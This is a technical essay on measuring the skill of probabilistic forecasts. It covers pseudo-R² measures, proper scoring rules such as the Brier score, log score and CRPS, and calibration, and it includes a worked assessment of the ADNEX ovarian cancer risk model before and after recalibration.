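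Correcting for the number of parameters works only if the analyst chose the predictors in advance. If the analyst picks the best of 400 noise predictors, twice its gain in log-likelihood will be about 10, compared with an average of 1 for a noise predictor chosen beforehand, but the correction is still for one parameter.

Cross-validation can handle this situation. The analyst divides the cases into perhaps ten parts, fits the model to nine of them and scores it on the tenth, then repeats this until every case has an out-of-sample forecast. The analyst has to choose the predictors from scratch in each round, because choosing them once using all the cases lets the held-out outcomes influence the forecasts. Cross-validation can't show how the model will do in a different population.

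### Li's correction

Li corrects the Cox–Snell R² in a similar way. Write p₁ and p₀ for the number of parameters in the model and the null model, including the constant term. The estimate for new cases is

1 − ((n − p₀) / (n − p₁))² × (L₀/L₁)^(2/n)

Without the square, the formula estimates how well the model would do with the best possible coefficients. The square also accounts for the performance lost by having to estimate those coefficients. For yes-or-no outcomes, Li then divides by the largest possible value, much as Nagelkerke did.

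For the ten noise predictors, the uncorrected Cox–Snell R² is about 0.10. Before the final division, the version without the square gives −0.01 and the version with it gives −0.12. For UCLA's 200 students and three predictors, the corresponding values are 0.30, 0.29 and 0.28, so the correction makes little difference. When the number of predictors is small compared with the number of cases, Li's penalty for new cases is almost the same as the penalty in the adjusted McFadden R². In one of Li's simulated data sets, the formula also matched leave-one-out cross-validation, which refits the model once for every case.

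In a more demanding experiment, Li tested the measure as a way to choose predictors. Each of 100 simulated data sets had 500 cases and 400 candidate predictors: ten with strong effects, ten with weak effects and 380 with none. Li used the LASSO, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero, to order the candidates. A predictor stayed in the model if the increase in corrected R² for new cases, relative to the remaining uncertainty, passed a threshold of 0.05. Li used the same cases to order and evaluate the predictors in one version, and in the other used 200 cases for ordering and the remaining 300 for evaluation.

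| Method | Noise among selected predictors | Strong effects found | Weak effects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO with cross-validation | 81% | 100% | 58% |
| Li's criterion, same cases | 14% | 99.7% | 8% |
| Li's criterion, separate cases | 6% | 86% | 3% |

The table shows that most of the fall in the share of noise, from 80% to 6%, comes from the threshold, which lowers it to 14% without data splitting. Splitting removes more noise but misses one strong effect in seven, and nearly all the weak effects are lost with or without it. Li's abstract therefore overstates the result when it presents the fall as a success for splitting that preserves the real signals. Losing these effects may be acceptable for forecasting, where including weak predictors can reduce accuracy, but not for a study of what causes a disease.

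Splitting the cases is more valuable for getting a reliable estimate of R². As noise predictors entered the model, the 95% confidence intervals for the overall R² contained the true value only 32% of the time when the same cases served both purposes, compared with 96% when each purpose had separate cases.

Li also analyzed gut bacteria in 328 people to predict Parkinson's disease from 378 variables. Using all the data twice gave about 20 significant predictors and an R² of 81%. With separate data, the best model had four predictors and an R² of 34%, so the 81% is no guide to how well the disease can be predicted. Even 34% may be slightly too high, because Li chose the number of predictors on the evaluation cases.

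### The skill that the forecasts imply

A better yardstick than a fixed range is the skill that a model would have if its own probabilities were true. An evaluator can calculate this implied skill from the forecasts alone, using the formulas for the highest attainable value with p in place of q:

Implied Brier skill score = Var(p) / (p̄(1 − p̄))

Implied McFadden R² = 1 − (mean entropy of the forecasts) / (entropy of p̄)

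The evaluator then compares the implied value with the one achieved on new cases:

| Forecasts | True risks | Implied Brier skill score | Achieved Brier skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 1.5% and 0.5% | 1.5% and 0.5% | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.93 |

The value of 0.0025 is small, but it is exactly as large as it should be. The forecasts in the third row are overconfident and perform far worse than they imply. Those in the last row are underconfident, so the model needs recalibrating even though its value is high, at 0.93.

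A formal test for this comparison already exists. Spiegelhalter's test, one of those that Ebrahim and El-Kotory review, checks whether the Brier score differs from the value that the forecasts imply. Each case contributes

(y − p)² − p(1 − p) = (y − p)(1 − 2p)

and the test divides the sum by its standard deviation under the forecasts, the square root of Σ(1 − 2p)²p(1 − p). With 100 cases in each group, the expected result is about 9.4 standard deviations for the overconfident forecasts and −4.2 for the cautious ones. The factor 1 − 2p is zero at p = 0.5, so the test can't detect errors in forecasts of 50%.

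Comparing the McFadden R² a model achieves with the value its forecasts imply requires new cases, because the two are always equal on the fitting data for a logistic regression with a constant term. The log score of a case is −y ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(1 − p), and fitting leaves the errors y − p uncorrelated with the log odds. Replacing y with p therefore doesn't change the total, so the mean log score equals the mean entropy of the forecasts. On its fitting data, the model with ten noise predictors has implied and achieved values of about 0.07. On new cases, the implied value is still about 0.07, but the achieved value is about −0.07.

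Bröcker and Bach (2025), in *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules*, developed a related measure for a puzzle in climate forecasting. Forecasters run a model many times from slightly different starting points, and the average of the runs sometimes predicts the real climate better than it predicts the individual runs. To generalize the usual diagnostic, the paper compares the implied skill with the skill that the forecasts would achieve after perfect recalibration. Its skill scores are plain ratios of the forecast's score to the reference's score, so lower is better:

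Ratio of skill scores = (implied score ratio) / (score ratio after recalibration)

A value above 1 means that the recalibrated forecasts do better than the original forecasts imply. Under the Brier score, forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 for true risks of 0.7 and 0.3 have a ratio of 0.36/0.84 = 0.43. If the true risks are instead 0.99 and 0.01, the same forecasts have a ratio of 0.36/0.04, or about 9.

Bröcker and Bach tried the log-score version on 100 simulated forecasts of a yes-or-no event. When the forecasts' signal had the right strength, the ratio was 0.89, with a 95% bootstrap interval from 0.83 to 1.04. When the signal was too weak, the ratio was 1.09, with an interval from 1.05 to 1.36. The measure detected the problem, but the bootstrap median was 1.18, well above the estimate, which suggests that 100 forecasts are barely enough. For winter forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation,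 a pressure pattern that affects European weather, the ratio was 0.98, with an interval from 0.95 to 1.23. Those data covered only 1981 to 2009 and gave no evidence of the puzzle.

The ratio can mislead anyone who will use the original forecasts. Suppose a model swaps the two groups' risks, forecasting 0.3 where the true risk is 0.7 and 0.7 where it is 0.3. Recalibration reverses the swap, so the ratio is a perfect 1, but the original forecasts have an achieved Brier skill score of −0.48, compared with an implied score of 0.16. A finished model should therefore be judged first by the achieved skill of its original forecasts.

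## Applying the measures to quantities, counts and several categories

Models also forecast heights, numbers of doctor visits and answers on a four-point scale. McFadden's R² already breaks down for height. Suppose that adults' heights have a standard deviation of 10 cm and that a model reduces this to 8 cm, with normal distributions in both cases. In meters, the same standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.08:

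| | Centimeters | Meters |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log score, null model | 3.72 | −0.88 |
| Mean log score, model | 3.50 | −1.11 |
| McFadden's R² | 0.06 | −0.25 |
| Cox–Snell R² | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The model beats the null model in both columns, but its McFadden R² is negative in meters and would be 6.8 in units of 40 cm.

For a quantity, the log score is −ln f(y), where f is the forecast's probability density. A density is a probability per unit of the outcome, so switching from centimeters to meters multiplies every density by 100 and lowers every log score by ln 100 = 4.61. The model's improvement over the null model stays at 0.22, but McFadden's R² divides it by the null model's score, so R² changes with the unit. The log score of a density can also be negative, whereas McFadden's R² requires a score that can't fall below zero.

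### Why exponentiating helps

Li solves the problem by replacing each mean log score S with exp(2S). A change of unit multiplies this quantity by the same number for both models, and the number cancels in the ratio:

Cox–Snell R² = 1 − exp(2S₁) / exp(2S₀)

For a normal forecast with the correct standard deviation σ, exp(2S) is about 17.1σ². The Cox–Snell R² for the heights is therefore 1 − 8²/10² = 0.36, the same as the ordinary R². The Cox–Snell R² can come arbitrarily close to 1 with densities, so it needs the Nagelkerke correction only for categories and counts.

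The argument also applies to nonlinear changes of scale. If an analyst converts incomes and their forecast distributions to logarithms, every model's mean log score shifts by the same amount, so the Cox–Snell R² doesn't change, though the ordinary R² usually does. For densities, this is a much stronger reason to prefer the Cox–Snell R² to McFadden's than any argument about yes-or-no outcomes.

### What the mean forecast leaves out

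Li's objection that variance-based measures evaluate only the mean matters little for yes-or-no outcomes. It does matter for quantities, because two forecasts of a quantity can have the same mean but different spreads.

Suppose that on any given day, two weather services forecast the same mean temperature. The errors have a standard deviation of 1 degree on half of the days and 3 degrees on the other half. Service A knows which days are which and reports the right spread for each. Service B reports a variance of 5 every day, the average of the two error variances, 1 and 9. The temperature has a variance of 10, and the reference forecast is a normal distribution with that variance.

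| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary R² of the mean forecast | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mean log score | 1.97 | 2.22 |
| Cox–Snell R² | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Knowing the spread raises A's Cox–Snell R². Li shows that when all the forecasts have the same shape, this measure compares geometric means of their variances. A's variances of 1 and 9 have a geometric mean of 3, so its Cox–Snell R² is 1 − 3/10 = 0.70. The ordinary R² is enough for someone who uses only the forecast mean, but not for a road authority that needs the probability of frost.

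### Counts and the deviance R²

A Poisson regression, the standard model for counts, forecasts a mean μ for each case and assumes that the count's variance is also μ. This makes squared error a poor basis for an R². A patient expected to make 100 visits contributes about 100 times as much squared error as one expected to make one, even if both forecasts are right. Giles (2019) therefore calls the R² based on raw errors "generally a very poor choice" for counts.

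McFadden's R² can't reach 1 for a Poisson model, because that would require a log-likelihood of zero. The best-fitting Poisson model is the saturated model, which has a separate parameter for every case and so forecasts a mean equal to each observed count. But a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2 gives a count of 2 a probability of only 0.27, so even the saturated log-likelihood, ln Lₛ, is below zero.

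Cameron and Windmeijer (1996), in *R-Squared measures for Count Data Regression Models*, proposed several alternatives and preferred one based on the deviance, which is twice the gap in log-likelihood between the saturated model and the fitted one. It divides the model's gain by the largest gain available:

Deviance R² = (ln L₁ − ln L₀) / (ln Lₛ − ln L₀)

For a fitted Poisson regression with a constant term, this becomes

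Deviance R² = 1 − Σ[y ln(y/μ) − (y − μ)] / Σ y ln(y/ȳ)

where y ln y counts as 0 if y is 0. Suppose that four patients make 0, 2, 2 and 4 visits, and that a model forecasts a mean of 1 for the first two patients and 3 for the others. The log-likelihoods are −7.02 for the null model, −5.97 for the fitted model and −4.25 for the saturated model. The deviance R² is 0.38. McFadden's R² is only 0.15, and its largest possible value is 1 − 4.25/7.02 = 0.40. The two measures always differ by this factor:

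McFadden's R² = (1 − ln Lₛ/ln L₀) × deviance R²

For real data on doctor visits, *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* reports a deviance R² of 0.221 and a McFadden R² of 0.156, so the McFadden value is 0.71 times the deviance value.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the saturated log-likelihood is zero and the McFadden and deviance R² are equal, but only if each case has its own row in the data. In the ten-case example from the first section, forecasts of 0.8 and 0.2 have a McFadden R² of 0.28. If the analyst enters the same data as one row per group, with events in "4 of 5" and "1 of 5" cases, the saturated model also forecasts 0.8 and 0.2, so the deviance R² rises to 1 even though the forecasts are the same.

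Cameron and Windmeijer (1997), in *An R-squared Measure of Goodness of Fit*, extended the measure to a family of models that includes logit, probit, gamma and exponential regression. In linear regression it equals the ordinary R². Li objects that the saturated model is ill-defined for continuous outcomes and that the measure still depends on scale. The first objection is right if the model also estimates the spread, because a saturated normal model could then shrink the spread to zero, making the likelihood infinite. The second holds for nonlinear transformations such as taking logarithms, but not for a simple change of units, which leaves the ordinary R² unchanged.

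Counts often vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, so the negative binomial model adds a dispersion parameter α. Giles gives a deviance R² for this model that uses the fitted model's estimate of α in both the numerator and the denominator. The R² values of two models with different estimates of α are therefore on different scales, even for the same cases. The mean log score is safer for comparing these models with each other or with a Poisson model, because in all of them it is the average log of the probability given to the observed count.

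### Several categories

The log score depends only on the probability given to the category that occurred, so McFadden's, Cox–Snell and Nagelkerke's R² work for any number of categories. The null model forecasts each category with probability πₖ, its overall share, and its mean log score is H₀ = −Σ πₖ ln πₖ. For several categories, the Brier score is the sum over categories of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for the category that occurred, 0 for the rest). With two categories, this sum is twice the usual Brier score, but the skill score is unchanged.

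The remaining measures carry over less well:

| Measure | Unordered categories | Ordered categories |
|---|---|---|
| Three likelihood-based R²s | Yes | Yes, but they ignore the order |
| Brier skill score | Yes | Yes, but it ignores the order |
| Tjur's R² | One category at a time | One cut-off at a time |
| R² of numerical codes | No | Depends on the codes |
| McKelvey–Zavoina R² | No | Yes, with a latent variable |
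| Ranked probability skill score | No | Yes |

Analysts often number ordered categories 1, 2, 3 and so on, then calculate an ordinary R². Yanchenko (2025), in *Pseudo-R2D2 prior for high-dimensional ordinal regression*, argues against this because using means and variances assumes that the categories are equally spaced. For example, suppose half of one group of patients rate a drug as poor and half as fair, while half of a second group of the same size rate it as fair and half as good. A model that forecasts these shares exactly has an R² of 0.50 with codes of 1, 2 and 3, but 0.38 with codes of 1, 2 and 10, which preserve the order. McFadden's R², which Yanchenko uses instead, is 0.33 for any codes.

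But McFadden's R² treats a near miss like a distant one. Suppose a patient rates the drug as excellent, and two forecasts both gave that answer a probability of 0.3:

| | Poor | Fair | Good | Excellent | Log score | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecast | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.54 |
| Second forecast | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.20 | 1.10 |

The ranked probability score (RPS) favors the first forecast, which put most of the remaining probability next to the right answer. For K categories it is

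RPS = Σ (Pₖ − Oₖ)², summed over k = 1 to K − 1

where Pₖ is the forecast probability of category k or lower, and Oₖ is 1 if the outcome was in that range and 0 otherwise. For the first forecast the sum is 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.7² = 0.54. Each term is the Brier score of a yes-or-no question, such as whether the rating was fair or worse. Honest probabilities minimize the expected value of every term, so the RPS is proper. Its skill score uses the overall category shares as the reference forecast.

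### The continuous ranked probability score

A quantity has a possible cut-off at every value, so the sum becomes an integral. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) of a forecast with cumulative distribution function F is

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if it was and 0 if it wasn't. Jordan and colleagues also give a form that is easier to compute:

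CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. Suppose a weather model's three runs predict 2, 4 and 9 mm of rain, and 5 mm falls. The average distance from the outcome is (3 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2.67. The average distance between two draws, counting a run paired with itself, is 28/9 = 3.11. The CRPS is therefore 2.67 − 1.56 = 1.11 mm.

The CRPS does not require a density, so it suits forecasts that consist only of simulated values. For a single-valued forecast, it reduces to the absolute error. Under a normal forecast, it is less sensitive to extreme outcomes than the log score, because for large errors it grows in proportion to the error, while the log score grows with the square of the error.

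The CRPS skill score usually uses the distribution of all observed outcomes as its reference forecast. In the height example, it is 0.20 in both centimeters and meters, because changing the unit multiplies the CRPS of the forecast and of the reference by the same factor. This is lower than the ordinary R² of 0.36 because the CRPS scales with the standard deviation, which fell by 20%, rather than with the variance. The CRPS skill scores of the two weather services are 0.36 for A and 0.32 for B, so this measure also rewards knowing the spread.

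*Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (Arnold, Walz and colleagues, 2023) splits the mean CRPS into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty, which makes the skill score an R\*. The difficult step is recalibration. If every forecast distribution is different, only one outcome follows each, so replacing a forecast with the outcomes that followed it produces a perfect forecast and makes the split useless. Treating each cut-off as a separate yes-or-no question avoids this, but doesn't evaluate the forecast distribution as a whole. The paper instead extends isotonic regression to whole distributions, assuming that outcomes tend to be higher when the forecast distribution is higher. The resulting miscalibration and discrimination terms can't be negative.

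### When a few uncertain cases dominate

Changing the unit for all cases doesn't affect the CRPS skill score, but differences in scale between cases do. Bolin and Wallin illustrate this with two normally distributed quantities whose standard deviations are 0.1 and 1. Suppose that model A doubles the first standard deviation and gets the second right, while model B gets the first right and makes the second 30% too large. Both forecast the correct means. The errors add these amounts to the expected mean scores:

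| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 0.0046 | 0.0055 |
| Scaled CRPS | 0.069 | 0.012 |
| Log score | 0.159 | 0.029 |

A has the better CRPS despite its much larger relative error, because that error is in the quantity with the smaller scale. In a map of measurements, isolated locations would dominate the score as the larger-scale quantity does here, because their forecasts are the most uncertain.

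Dividing each case's CRPS by a reference forecast's score would even out the scales but generally make the measure improper. Bolin and Wallin divide by the forecast's own spread instead and add a charge for that spread. With the sign reversed so that lower is better, their score is

Scaled CRPS = E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ ln E|X − X′|

Without the logarithm, a forecaster could improve the score by exaggerating the uncertainty. To see why the full score is proper, let e be a forecast's expected CRPS if outcomes were drawn from that forecast. Apart from constants, the scaled score is CRPS/e + ln e. Let h be the expected CRPS of the honest forecast. No other forecast has a lower expected CRPS, so any forecast's expected scaled score is at least h/e + ln e. This expression is smallest when e = h, and the honest forecast achieves that minimum.

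In 500 simulated series with changing volatility, the scaled CRPS and the log score identified the correct model about equally often, and the ordinary CRPS did so much less often. However, the scaled CRPS includes a logarithm that changes with the unit of measurement and can make the score negative. A skill score built on it would therefore fail as McFadden's R² does for densities, so analysts should instead report the difference between two models' mean scaled scores.

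Giving every scale equal weight isn't always desirable. Bolin and Wallin point out that if a health agency forecasts the number of people with a disease in each county, removing the effect of scale would give a person in a small county more weight than one in a large county. The ordinary CRPS is also the natural choice if the loss from an error is proportional to its absolute size.

### R\* for means and quantiles

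Many models forecast a single number, and the right score then depends on what the number represents. Squared error suits a mean, because the mean minimizes its expected value. For a quantile at level α, such as the value that 75% of outcomes will not exceed, the usual penalty for a forecast x is

2(1{x ≥ y} − α)(x − y)

For α = 0.75, the penalty is 1.5 for a forecast 1 unit too low and 0.5 for a forecast 1 unit too high. For the median, the penalty is the absolute error. The CRPS of a full distribution equals the average penalty for its quantiles over all levels from 0 to 1. Arnold and colleagues omit the factor of 2 from this relation, which would give half the CRPS.

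Gneiting and Resin show that R\* covers both cases. With squared error it is the ordinary R², and with the quantile penalty it is R¹, a measure that Roger Koenker and José Machado proposed in 1999. Their example uses a small data set from the statistician Tarald Kvålseth and two straight lines, one fitted to the mean and the other to the median:

| | Mean regression | Median regression |
|---|---|---|
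| R² (squared error) | 0.779 | 0.725 |
| R¹ (absolute error) | 0.611 | 0.692 |
| Miscalibration, squared error | 1.25 | 1.89 |
| Miscalibration, absolute error | 0.57 | 0.33 |

Each line does better on the score it minimizes. Both lines put the cases in the same order, so isotonic recalibration gives them the same discrimination, which is 10.593 out of an uncertainty of 12.000 under squared error and 2.333 out of 2.889 under absolute error. The lines differ only in miscalibration, which here means that a forecast of the median is not a good forecast of the mean, and vice versa. Which line is better depends on whether the forecast is meant to give the mean or the median.

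Gneiting and Resin also apply R\* to the Bank of England's inflation forecasts. One quarter ahead, R\* is 0.50 for the probability that inflation will not exceed the 2% target and 0.53 for the 75% quantile. It falls at longer horizons and is negative from four quarters onward, which means that constantly forecasting the overall frequency or quantile of the observed inflation rates would have scored better than the Bank's forecasts. The Bank could not have known those values in advance.

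## Reporting the result: an ovarian cancer model assessed step by step

The ADNEX model estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Doctors can use the estimate to choose between conservative and advanced surgery, or to decide whether to refer a woman to a cancer center. ADNEX's developers fitted the model to data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. In *Comparison of the ADNEX and ROMA risk prediction models*, Ceusters and Van Calster (2024) tested it on women who had surgery between 2015 and 2019 at five cancer centers and one other hospital. Tissue samples determined the final diagnosis.

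Van Calster and colleagues use 894 of these women to illustrate 32 performance measures. The tumor was malignant in 434 of them, a base rate of 0.485. Forecasting 0.485 for every woman gives a Brier score of 0.250 and a mean log score of 0.693. The skill scores below are relative to this reference forecast, and they apply to women whose doctors had already decided to operate.

### Logistic recalibration

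The original forecasts were too low. They add up to about 353 cancers, and there were 434. Logistic recalibration corrects this kind of error with two numbers:

ln(p_new / (1 − p_new)) = α + β · ln(p / (1 − p))

Changing α moves all the forecasts up or down. A β below 1 pulls their log odds together, and a β above 1 spreads them out. A logistic regression of the outcomes on the original log odds estimates α and β.

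For ADNEX, β was 0.934, with a 95% interval from 0.83 to 1.05, so the spread of the forecasts was about right. With β held at 1, the estimate of α was 0.810. This correction multiplies every woman's forecast odds by e^0.81, or about 2.25, which turns a forecast of 10% into one of 20%.

After recalibration, the same regression gives an α of exactly 0 and a β of exactly 1 because it is run on the data used to fit the recalibration. The improved values are therefore in-sample, but this exaggerates the improvement very little. By the formula k/(2nH₀), two useless parameters would add about 0.002 to McFadden's R² with 894 cases, and the actual gain was 0.053. This analysis doesn't test whether the same correction would suit another hospital.

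### The values before and after

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concordance index (AUROC) | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Brier score | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| Brier skill score | 0.469 | 0.526 |
| Mean log score | 0.414 | 0.377 |
| McFadden's R² | 0.403 | 0.456 |
| Cox–Snell R² | 0.427 | 0.469 |
| Nagelkerke's R² | 0.570 | 0.625 |
| Tjur's R² | 0.509 | 0.525 |

Recalibration with a positive β doesn't change the order of the forecasts, so the concordance index (called the AUROC in most medical papers) stays the same, and all the gains in the other rows come from better calibration. Recalibration reduced the miscalibration term in the Brier score decomposition by about 0.014. The square root of that is 0.12, so the original forecasts typically differed from the recalibrated ones by about 12 percentage points.

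The mean and spread of the original forecasts also imply a Brier skill score of about 0.54, but the forecasts achieved 0.469. After recalibration, the implied and achieved scores are nearly equal.

The 95% intervals for the Brier skill score are 0.412 to 0.527 before recalibration and 0.475 to 0.576 after it. The intervals overlap, but both sets of forecasts are for the same women, so the improvement should be assessed with a paired comparison. The log-likelihood rose from −370 to −337, which gives a likelihood-ratio statistic of 66 for two parameters, above the 5% threshold of 5.99.

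The preprint's results table wrongly gives the total log loss after recalibration as 377. It should be 337, because the log-likelihood is −337. The printed interval, 307 to 368, doesn't contain 377 either. McFadden's R² is also consistent with 337. The null model's log-likelihood is −894 × 0.6927 = −619.3, and 1 − 337/619.3 is 0.456, as reported, whereas 377 would give 0.391. The value to quote is 337, once checked against the table in the journal version.

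### Why Tjur's R² also improved

Tjur's R² is improper, yet it rose when the forecasts got better. The group means explain why. They follow from Tjur's R² and the overall mean forecast:

| Mean forecast | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant tumors | 0.657 | 0.756 |
| Benign tumors | 0.148 | 0.231 |
| Difference (Tjur's R²) | 0.509 | 0.525 |

Recalibration raised the mean forecast for both groups, but more for malignant tumors than for benign ones. This is because most benign tumors had forecasts close to 0, where the S-shaped curve is nearly flat, while many malignant tumors had forecasts nearer the middle, where it is steep.

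Tjur's R² was 0.040 above the Brier skill score before recalibration and 0.001 below it afterwards, a near match, as the identity for calibrated forecasts implies. The variance ratio V, which equals twice Tjur's R² minus the Brier skill score, fell from 0.549 to 0.524, nearly equal to the other two.

An improper measure can therefore sometimes move in the right direction. But Tjur's R² rose by only 0.016, while the Brier skill score rose by 0.057. Tjur's R² happened to rise because ADNEX's main fault was that its forecasts were too low. If they had been too extreme, recalibration would have pulled them together and Tjur's R² would probably have fallen, as it does when forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 are corrected to 0.7 and 0.3.

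### What happens at the 10% threshold

Guidelines often recommend advanced surgery when the probability of malignancy is at least 10%. This threshold implies that finding one more cancer is worth up to nine unnecessary advanced operations. Net benefit builds that exchange rate into a single number:

Net benefit = (true positives)/n − (false positives)/n × θ/(1 − θ)

Tumors with a forecast at or above the threshold θ are true positives if malignant and false positives if benign. At θ = 0.1, the factor θ/(1 − θ) is 1/9.

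| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 414 | 427 |
| False positives | 164 | 269 |
| Share classified correctly | 0.794 | 0.691 |
| Youden index | 0.597 | 0.399 |
| Net benefit | 0.443 | 0.444 |

Recalibration raised many forecasts above the 10% threshold, which led to 13 more cancers being found but also to 105 more unnecessary operations. At that threshold, finding one cancer is worth nine unnecessary operations, so the 13 cancers are worth 117 and net benefit rose slightly. The share classified correctly fell sharply because it counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation as equally bad. Someone who judged the recalibration by that share, or by the Youden index, would have rejected it even though it improved net benefit.

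Advanced surgery for all 894 women would have a net benefit of 0.485 − 0.515/9 = 0.428. Both versions of ADNEX do only slightly better at this threshold. The gain is small despite a Brier skill score of about 0.5 because almost half the tumors are malignant, which makes advanced surgery for everyone a reasonable policy at such a low threshold.

### Which measures to report

Van Calster and colleagues judge the 32 measures by two criteria. A measure should be proper, and it should either be purely statistical or correctly account for the consequences of wrong decisions. Seventeen measures meet both criteria and fourteen meet one. The F1 score, which combines the share of cancers found with the share of positive predictions that are correct, meets neither.

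| What is measured | Number of measures | Meet both criteria | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 3 | 1 | Report the concordance index |
| Calibration | 6 | 6 | Report a calibration plot; single numbers are optional |
| Overall performance | 9 | 7 | Proper measures are optional; avoid Tjur's R² and the mean absolute error |
| Classification | 11 | 0 | Avoid summary measures; others only in pairs, as description |
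| Clinical utility | 3 | 3 | Report net benefit or expected cost, with a curve over thresholds |

They also recommend plotting the distribution of forecasts for each outcome, here one for malignant tumors and one for benign ones. The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2025), keeps the same count and the same four essentials.

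The optional group includes the Brier score, the log score, the Brier skill score and the three likelihood-based R²s. The argument for making them optional is that a modeler can learn what to fix from separate checks of discrimination and calibration. A model with poor discrimination needs better predictors, while one with poor calibration may need only a correction like the one above. This argument is fair, because a modeler couldn't tell from a Brier skill score of 0.469 alone that a two-number correction could raise it to 0.526.

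The integrated calibration index and the expected calibration error, two measures of average calibration error, are not strictly proper, although the preprint classifies them as such. In a large population, forecasting the true base rate for everyone scores as well on them as forecasting the true risks. The preprint's simulation could not reveal this because none of its ten distorted forecasts was constant. Both measures also count random deviations as miscalibration. After recalibration, ADNEX had an expected calibration error of 0.017, below its own bootstrap interval of 0.019 to 0.050, probably because resampling adds such deviations.

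The plot is more informative. For the original forecasts, the curve of observed frequencies lies above the diagonal almost everywhere, so the model underestimated the risk for nearly all women.

### A single score for ranking models

This advice is for judging one model. Van Calster and colleagues say that proper overall measures become more useful for comparing models or selecting one, and here the case for a single score is strong. If one model has the better concordance index and another the better calibration, the two measures have different units and provide no way to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

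*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from breast cancer screening. A model built from many decision trees had a lower concordance index than a logistic regression (0.574 against 0.606) but a slightly better log score (0.155 against 0.156). Splitting the log score into its parts showed that the tree model's better calibration outweighed its worse discrimination. The difference of 0.001 is too small to matter much, but the method measures poor calibration and poor discrimination on the same scale.

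Few machine learning researchers work this way. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. At two of the conferences, more than half the papers on binary classifiers reported accuracy, while fewer than 15% reported a proper score.

Hoessly also defends using the Brier score to compare models on the same data, provided that calibration is also checked separately. The concordance index can't replace a proper score here because it would be the same for the original and recalibrated versions of ADNEX.

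### The objection from clinical usefulness

A proper score can still choose the wrong model for a particular decision. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* makes the point with a disease that is fatal if missed but easy to treat. One patient in five has it, and two tests are available. Suppose that each test's forecasts are the disease rates among the people who test positive and negative, so that both are perfectly calibrated:

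| | Specific test | Sensitive test |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sick people who test positive | 50% | 95% |
| Share of healthy people who test negative | 95% | 50% |
| Brier score | 0.117 | 0.139 |
| Brier skill score | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| McFadden's R² | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Net benefit at a 5% threshold | 0.098 | 0.169 |

The high-specificity test does better on the Brier score and both pseudo-R²s, even though it misses half of the people with the disease. At a 5% threshold, its net benefit is below the 0.158 from treating everyone. Recalibration can't help, because the forecasts are already calibrated.

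This can happen even with a proper score, which guarantees only that no forecast scores better on average than the true probability. The more useful of two imperfect forecasts can still score worse. In an example Hoessly repeats, the true risk is 10%. A forecast of 0% has an expected Brier score of 0.100 and a forecast of 25% has a worse one, 0.1125, yet most doctors would rather be told 25% if the disease is dangerous.

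Flores and colleagues reply that the fault lies in the range of thresholds: the Brier score also counts thresholds such as 60%, which nobody would use for this disease. Their remedy is to average the cost of decisions over a plausible range from a to b. The calculation moves every forecast below a up to a and every forecast above b down to b, and does the same to the outcomes of 0 and 1:

Bounded Brier score = [mean of (y − clipped p)² − mean of (y − clipped y)²] / (b − a)

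For thresholds between 5% and 20%, the specific test scores 0.160 and the sensitive test 0.117. Lower is better, so the ranking now agrees with net benefit. (The formula uses the same costs as the earlier Murphy curves, 2θ and 2(1 − θ). Flores and colleagues omit the factor of 2, which doesn't change any ranking.) The bounded score is proper but not strictly proper, because it doesn't distinguish between two forecasts below 5% or two above 20%.

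The choice of range can reverse a ranking in real data as well. Authorities disagree on whether to offer the preventive drug tamoxifen at a breast cancer risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. Flores and colleagues trained a second tree model with an internal threshold of 2%. Its ordinary Brier score was 58% higher than that of the other models (0.0415 against 0.0263), which made it a bad model for telling a woman her risk. But between 1.66% and 3% its bounded score was 18% lower, so it was the best model for deciding who should be offered the drug.

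So the objection refutes the claim that a high pseudo-R² makes a model useful, but it doesn't rule out proper scores in general. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) finds that net benefit and the loss that underlies the Brier score always pick the same model at any single threshold. They can disagree only when an analyst combines thresholds, because the two measures weight the thresholds differently. For ADNEX, clinicians from several countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%, and throughout that range the model had a higher net benefit than operating on everyone or on no one. This is much better evidence for using the model than a Brier skill score of 0.469, though it still depends on doctors acting on the forecasts and on advanced surgery helping as much as the thresholds imply.

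### A template for the report

Incomplete reports are common even for this well-studied model. *ADNEX risk prediction model for diagnosis of ovarian cancer*, a review of 47 validation studies, found that they reported on average 61% of the items in TRIPOD, the standard checklist for prediction models. For a pseudo-R², a handful of items is enough. Here they are for the original ADNEX forecasts:

| Item | Entry |
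|---|---|
| Cases | 894 women who had surgery in 2015–2019 |
| In-sample or out-of-sample | Out-of-sample; the fitting data ended in 2012 |
| Base rate | 434/894 = 0.485 |
| Reference forecast | 0.485 for every woman |
| Raw proper score | Brier score 0.133 (reference forecast: 0.250) |
| Measure and formula | Brier skill score, 1 − (model's Brier score)/(reference's Brier score) = 0.469 |
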